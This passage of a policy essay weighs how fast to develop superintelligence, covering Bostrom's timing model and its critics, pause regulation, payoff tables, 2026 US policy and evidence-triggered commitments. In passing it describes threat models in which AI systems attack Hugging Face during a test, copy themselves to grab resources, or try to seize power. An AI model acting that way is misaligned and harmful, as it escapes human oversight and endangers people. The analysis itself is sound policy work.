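*Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* makes a darker argument. It assumes that AI develops smoothly, that early systems are fairly well behaved and that no single group dominates. Even then, it argues, people can copy and alter digital minds, and the minds that grab the most resources will come to outnumber the rest. It guesses, with far from full certainty, that most ordinary humans would die 10 to 80 years later unless somebody built very strong safeguards early on. One reader replied that somebody who saw the first steam engines in 1712 couldn't have planned for everything that followed, and that trying to plan so far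 ahead for AI might make matters worse. The paper's argument is much more speculative than the one about governments and taxes, which doesn't assume that AI will spread through the solar system.

Barak thinks that if AI goes badly, the most likely explanation will be a "hot mess" of many causes. In his example, people blame AI for job losses and oppose new data centres. Computing power then runs short, and companies reserve it for their richest customers. After terrorists use AI in an attack, a frightened American government keeps all new models inside laboratories and security agencies. China responds with a secret programme, and eventually one side decides to strike while it has an advantage. The example ends in an arms race, but slower, more ordinary failures lead to it, and people could have stepped in at several points.

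Even if the United States built superintelligence first and kept it under control, Americans could lose influence over a government that no longer needed their work or taxes. Policy in the next few years could therefore matter for reasons that have little to do with who is ahead. A sprint to build superintelligence would make this loss of influence more likely if it led officials to postpone deciding who owns and oversees the AI.

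Barak worries in particular that legislatures and courts have been slower to adopt AI than the executive branch they are supposed to check. AI systems doing government jobs wouldn't leak, blow the whistle or resign if a president told them to investigate political opponents, and a committee that still read documents without AI couldn't keep up with them. He wants legislators, courts and journalists to have strong AI of their own to oversee the executive branch. Governments could begin providing it now, whether or not they decide to slow frontier AI development.

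## Choosing a pace without knowing which view is right

About 170,000 people die every day. If a superintelligence could cure most diseases and slow ageing, delaying it by a year could lead to tens of millions of deaths, even if the delay went to plan. In the formula for the gain from slowing, those deaths belong in B, which the earlier examples set at only 2. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to work out how much danger would be worth accepting to prevent those deaths.

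### What waiting costs people alive today

Nick Bostrom considers only the interests of people already alive. He compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery on a patient who will die without it. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left and that a successful superintelligence would cut everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old. People would then live about 1,400 more years on average. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching gives people more expected years of life as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, where x is the chance that it kills everyone. That is true for any x below about 97%.

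The 1,400 years do most of the work. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Nobody has to choose between now and never, however, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait while researchers make the system safer. Let p₀ be the chance of catastrophe today and s the rate at which safety work reduces it. People die at a rate m₀ of 1/40 a year before the launch and m₁ of 1/1,400 a year after a successful one. The best time to launch is then

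t* = (1/s) · ln[p₀(m₀ + s) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or immediately, if the result is negative. This amounts to launching as soon as the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + s). The starting risk affects how long that takes but not the level of risk at which to stop waiting.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch at or below | Wait if risk starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 31 years |
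| 10% | 19% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years in the top right corner, but his formula gives 31.)

A long wait is unnecessary if safety research progresses rapidly, and it reduces the risk too little to be worthwhile if progress is very slow. Someone pessimistic about safety research can therefore reach the alarming conclusion that AI development should go ahead immediately despite a high risk. For example, if the risk is 50% and falls by only 1% a year, people alive today do best, by this measure, not to wait.

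That answer changes sharply under different assumptions. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best wait in the same case becomes 29 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, the best wait drops back to zero. If people are somewhat averse to risk as well, it rises to 4.4 years. Bostrom says his adjustments don't overturn the general pattern of fairly short delays. That is true for most of his cases, but where the risk is high and safety research is slow, the best wait depends heavily on preferences that nobody has measured well.

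Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system. He therefore advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that people should reach AGI quickly and then pause before launching it. In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk starts at 50%, falling by 5% a year until then. Once AGI arrives, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, then 25% for a year, and more slowly after that. The best plan is to pause for 1.3 years before launching. If people could also shorten the five years before AGI, the best plan would be to build it immediately and still pause for 1.3 years. On his figures, they would launch with a 26% risk of catastrophe instead of 20%, in order to have superintelligence five years sooner.

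### Counting people who don't exist yet

For someone who cares mainly about whether humanity survives, deaths from old age during a delay matter much less. The main drawback of waiting is the chance that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered plague, destroys humanity in the meantime. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares that chance with the gain from further safety work. The best time to launch is when another year of work would improve the odds of survival by no more than those other dangers would reduce them.

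Applying this rule to one of Bostrom's cases, with a risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, shows how much difference it makes:

| What counts | Yearly danger while waiting | Launch at or below | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lives of people alive today | 2.5% chance of dying | 19% | 8 months |
| Humanity's survival | 1% chance of extinction | 8.7% | 7.9 years |
| Humanity's survival | 0.1% chance of extinction | 0.9% | 29 years |

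Binder was surprised how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Selfish people who want to survive should accept more risk, so better safety techniques might only persuade them to launch sooner. By contrast, *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* recalls that two decades ago Bostrom thought a delay of "over 10 million years" might be justified if it cut the risk to humanity's existence by one percentage point. He hasn't contradicted himself, since he was then counting everyone who might ever live. But a government that cares about both people alive today and those who might live later has to decide how much weight to give each group, which no timing model can determine.

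### Replies to Bostrom

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has long admired Bostrom's work, was appalled by the paper. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that Bostrom ignores future generations and most of what living people want. He thinks ordinary people would think you had lost your mind if you offered them a life of 1,000 years in return for even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone built superintelligence, and he notes that Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

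Bostrom says in the online discussion of his paper that he doesn't endorse counting only existing people. He thinks their interests may be one part of a more plausible view, and that it helps to work out one part at a time. He also says in the paper that its results don't by themselves support any policy. These points are a fair defence of the mathematics, but a weaker defence of the slogan, because the slogan is advice about speed.

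A reader in the same discussion argued that, by this reasoning, earlier generations would have had reason to gamble everything on a slim chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Another reader doubted that people care as much about the distant future as Bostrom's critics suppose. That reader noted that birth rates are falling, that politicians mostly argue about people alive today, and that in one survey, people who were asked the simplest version of the question didn't find human extinction uniquely bad.

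Even so, one feature of the model is hard to accept. Bostrom says in a footnote that the chance of catastrophe could also stand for the expected share of people who die, so his model treats a 30% chance that everybody dies as no worse than the certain death of 30% of people. Anyone who cares at all about humanity continuing should prefer the second, because the survivors could rebuild.

Medicine might also improve without superintelligence. In one of Bostrom's scenarios with a 50% risk, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3 if death rates fall sharply before the launch. He doesn't estimate how likely such a fall is, though he thinks the treatments needed for it are more plausible if AGI is decades away. Governments could make these treatments more likely by holding back frontier development while using existing models for drug research, so that fewer people would die during the wait.

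### Adding a deadline

Bostrom's main models have one decision-maker and no rival. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, adds a limit on delay so that the leader doesn't lose its place. He takes most of his figures from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The group describes development at full speed taking 18 months to go from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. In its worked example, people have a 75% chance of losing control during that time. The group suggests capping the risk each company may take at, say, 1% a month, and estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

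Keeping both the cap and a 12-month limit on delay turns out to be difficult:

1. Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows. Safety research has to halve the danger nearly six times.
2. On Gan's central assumption, each halving takes 2.9 months even if the company uses all its chips for safety research, so the work takes at least 17 months.
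3. The company has 30 months in total. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can keep both promises.

Gan's solution is to do the safety research first. In his scenario, companies' computing power quadruples in a year, so a company that starts development a year late can follow its original schedule with an eighth of its chips instead of half, and use the rest for safety. One version of this plan cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to work. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years, but they get nothing for the first two years. No company would accept that voluntarily. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, another version spends only 7.5 months on safety first, and customers lose 4.1%.

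Gan would pause early, while Bostrom would pause late. A late pause gives researchers a better system to study, but it can't undo the risks the company has already taken. *AI pause the case for ASAP* also disputes the usual reasons for waiting, such as the idea that researchers should save the pause because the public will tolerate only one short one. Nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides, and both plans depend on that amount.

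### Pause rules that outlast their purpose

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, doubts that a pause would be temporary. In *AI pause regs look risky* (2026), he writes that the word "pause" suggests a solution is near, though people have little reason to expect dramatic gains in their ability to control AI. If regulators can keep the rules in place until they stop worrying, the rules could last a very long time.

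He also expects powerful AI systems to spread. The cost of using AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen roughly tenfold a year, so many more firms and countries will soon be able to build or rent systems as powerful as the ones that worry regulators today. Inspectors would then have to watch ordinary chips as well as specialised ones, and perhaps eventually most software, because no clear line separates AI from other programs. Enforcing this everywhere would in effect require a world government. Regulating only the most powerful systems at any given time wouldn't solve the problem, because more and more developers would catch up with leaders who weren't allowed to advance.

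Hanson's tenfold figure is for the yearly fall in the cost of getting answers from AI, and the cost of training it may fall more slowly. If training costs fall threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, a run that costs $1 billion now would cost about $12 million in four years, compared with $100,000 at Hanson's rate. The slower fall would give inspectors more time but wouldn't remove the problem.

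A temporary pause can lead to a permanent shutdown or end with the work resuming. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on its plans to keep nuclear plants open longer, then decided to phase out nuclear power, and closed its last reactors in 2023. But biologists who stopped some gene-splicing experiments in 1974 resumed them under safety rules the following year or soon after, and the US government ended a 2014 pause on funding some dangerous virus research in 2017. In those two cases, people could write rules for continuing the work, but nobody yet knows how to write such rules for superintelligence.

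Hanson adds that people learn to control things mostly by working with examples of them, and a ban would stop that work. One of his readers replied that companies in a hurry make careless mistakes that existing knowledge could prevent, and guessed that such mistakes account for nearly half the risk of an unregulated race. The Hugging Face break-in fits that reply, since it depended partly on an ordinary security mistake, the kind that takes time and attention to fix but no scientific breakthrough.

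Supporters of a long halt, such as Scher and colleagues, concede many of its drawbacks but consider extinction worse. Hanson agrees that a bad enough danger could justify harmful rules, but he thinks AI is unlikely to kill everyone soon. Much of this disagreement about regulation is therefore about how large the danger is.

Bostrom lists other ways a pause could backfire. An exemption for national security could push the work into secret military programmes, and if chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, development could jump when it ended. He finds it relatively attractive for a leader to pause by giving up part of its own lead, because this needs no new agency and ends when a rival catches up, though that limit might also make the pause too short.

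### A worked choice

The table below uses invented payoffs to illustrate how good each policy would be in three possible worlds. Higher numbers are better.

| | Decisive race, AI controllable | Decisive race, AI uncontrollable | Race not decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 80 | 10 | 70 |
| Pace | 65 | 45 | 65 |
| Halt | 40 | 60 | 40 |

Multiplying each payoff by the chance of that world and adding the results gives a score for each policy:

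| Chances of the three worlds, in the same order | Accelerate | Pace | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45%, 10%, 45% | **68.5** | 63.0 | 42.0 |
| One third each | 53.3 | **58.3** | 46.7 |
| 10%, 80%, 10% | 23.0 | 49.0 | **56.0** |

In this example, people who disagree about whether the race is decisive may still choose the same policy, because accelerating is best in both the first world and the third. The chance that the AI is uncontrollable matters more. If the other two worlds are equally likely, accelerating is best when that chance is below about 22%, pacing is best from there to about 62%, and halting is best above that.

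This result depends on the payoffs, and different ones could make any of the policies look best. Pacing does well here largely because it scores 45 even when the AI is uncontrollable, on the assumption that people use the extra time to learn how to control it or to decide not to build it. Someone who thinks a year or two would achieve little might lower that score to 20. If the other two worlds are still equally likely, pacing is then never the best choice. Someone who shares Bostrom's view of the harm from delay would lower the scores for halting, and someone who gives great weight to future people might replace the 10 with a huge negative number.

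A cautious person might not estimate the probabilities at all and instead choose the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. At worst, accelerating scores 50 points below the best policy, halting 40 and pacing 15. Pacing looks safe by this test, again, only because its scores in the table are middling in every case. A slowdown too short to make the AI safe but long enough to lose the lead could be worse than either accelerating or halting.

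### What the camps agree on

Some measures are worth taking in all three worlds. In November 2025, the magazine Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by contributors to both works. They agree that AI will behave like a normal technology until somebody builds a strong form of AGI, and that such an AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. They disagree about how likely it is to arrive soon.

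The two groups therefore agree on a good deal of policy. Both think that alignment is unsolved and that AI shouldn't make important decisions or run critical systems. They favour transparency, audits and incident reporting, and want governments to employ people who can follow what AI companies are doing. They also agree that spreading AI through the economy is generally good, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad, so governments should watch for one. Most of these measures would help people find out what is happening, which is useful to both groups because each expects the evidence to support its view.

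Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend investments that would pay off whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, including skilled evaluators and forums where countries can coordinate. Spending on resilience would also pay off in either case. All of these measures have drawbacks. Sarma and colleagues warn that premature rules can favour large companies over new ones and discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued. One can also defend almost any precaution by pointing to a small chance of disaster, so calling a measure "useful in every scenario" shouldn't excuse anyone from weighing its drawbacks.

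Other measures help if one view is right and do harm if the other is. If AI is a gradual technology, releasing a model for anyone to download spreads its benefits and keeps power from concentrating. In a decisive race, it gives rivals the model for free. A single national AI project might let a country slow down near the decisive point without worrying about competition among its own companies. If there is no such point, the project concentrates power and wastes money. Chip export controls give more time to a leader that would use it on safety, but they reduce sales and may convince China that America is trying to win the race.

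Security against theft is easier to justify because even people who want to race need it, and it reduces the pressure to hurry. This holds only as long as the security doesn't hide safety results from outsiders.

### The policies of late 2026

The main American policy is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, whose administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean any kind of AI. Under a timetable announced on 3 December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX will form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January.

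The accord suits people who want to win the race and think careful companies can keep control, as well as people who expect gradual change and want better auditing. It offers little to people who think competition itself is the danger, because a company can meet every commitment without slowing down.

Three proposals in Congress go further, though none is law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. All three are therefore based on the assumption that one model could do enough harm to justify acting in advance.

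- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. It fits people who think dangerous models will be exceptions that officials can deal with as they appear.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. That assumes the danger comes mainly at release, though the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test.
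- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for some of the harm their models do, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It is the closest of the three to Amodei's idea of pacing, and takes recursive self-improvement most seriously.

However, most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If the length of the tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow 32-fold in that time. Such a delay would be reasonable if AI were advancing gradually, but it is poorly suited to a bill written for rapid progress.

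America's talks with China, which cover testing and the reporting of serious incidents, rest on the more modest idea that an accident could hurt both countries whoever is ahead, so they can share warnings and go on competing. Neither side has to believe that the other would give up a chance to win. The talks might still make a later agreement easier, because officials who have exchanged test results will know whom to call and what the other side measures. Bostrom suggests that if the two countries were roughly level as dangerous systems approached, they might both suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest AI centres were idle. Neither government has proposed anything like that.

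### Commitments triggered by agreed evidence

People who disagree about what will happen can still agree in advance on which events should trigger a response. A useful trigger specifies what to measure, who measures it, what result counts, what happens next and when the response ends. For example, Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should revise plans that assume slow progress once AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own. They would match each response to its own kind of evidence, so security measures would follow changes in what AI can do, while help for workers could wait for signs of lost jobs.

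People who disagree about how AI will develop could support the same law for different reasons. Suppose Congress required companies to cap their research computing for six months if three successive doublings of AI capability each took less time than the one before. Someone who expects gradual change would think the cap unlikely ever to apply, so they would give up little by agreeing to it. Someone who expects a sudden jump would get a slowdown when they most wanted one. Someone who favors racing China might also accept the law if the cap lapsed whenever independent testers found China less than three months behind.

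Bostrom gives some support for deciding this way. In one version of his model, researchers test the system each time their work has cut its risk by another fifth, and the chance of failing the test equals the remaining risk. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.5 years to 3.0 and cuts the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly raises the risk. People do better on average in both scenarios, but by less than 4%. The tests are weak, since a system with a 10% chance of killing everyone would pass nine times out of ten.

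The hardest choice is where to set the threshold. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding too much evidence before regulating can lead governments to neglect some risks systematically. A rule that takes effect only after an AI tries to seize power might come too late to work. But a threshold that is too low causes false alarms, and Bostrom fears that people who sat through a pointless pause would refuse a necessary one later. If AI is improving quickly, the threshold also has to leave time for testing, arguments and appeals. If it takes four months to confirm that a company has crossed the limit, the limit needs to be set at a level companies will reach at least four months before the danger it is meant to prevent.

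Companies also hold much of the evidence and have reasons to stay just under a limit. Sarma and colleagues describe how Meta submitted a specially tuned version of one of its models to a public leaderboard, and they note that leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years. A company that writes its own trigger can also change it when it is about to apply. A law based on triggers would need private tests that evaluators keep replacing, and it would need to require companies to report how much of their research AI does.

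An expiry date would answer part of Hanson's objection. A six-month cap that needs a vote to continue is much easier to end than a ban that needs a vote to repeal. But the cap would also lapse if a divided Congress couldn't agree to renew it, even if the danger that triggered it remained.
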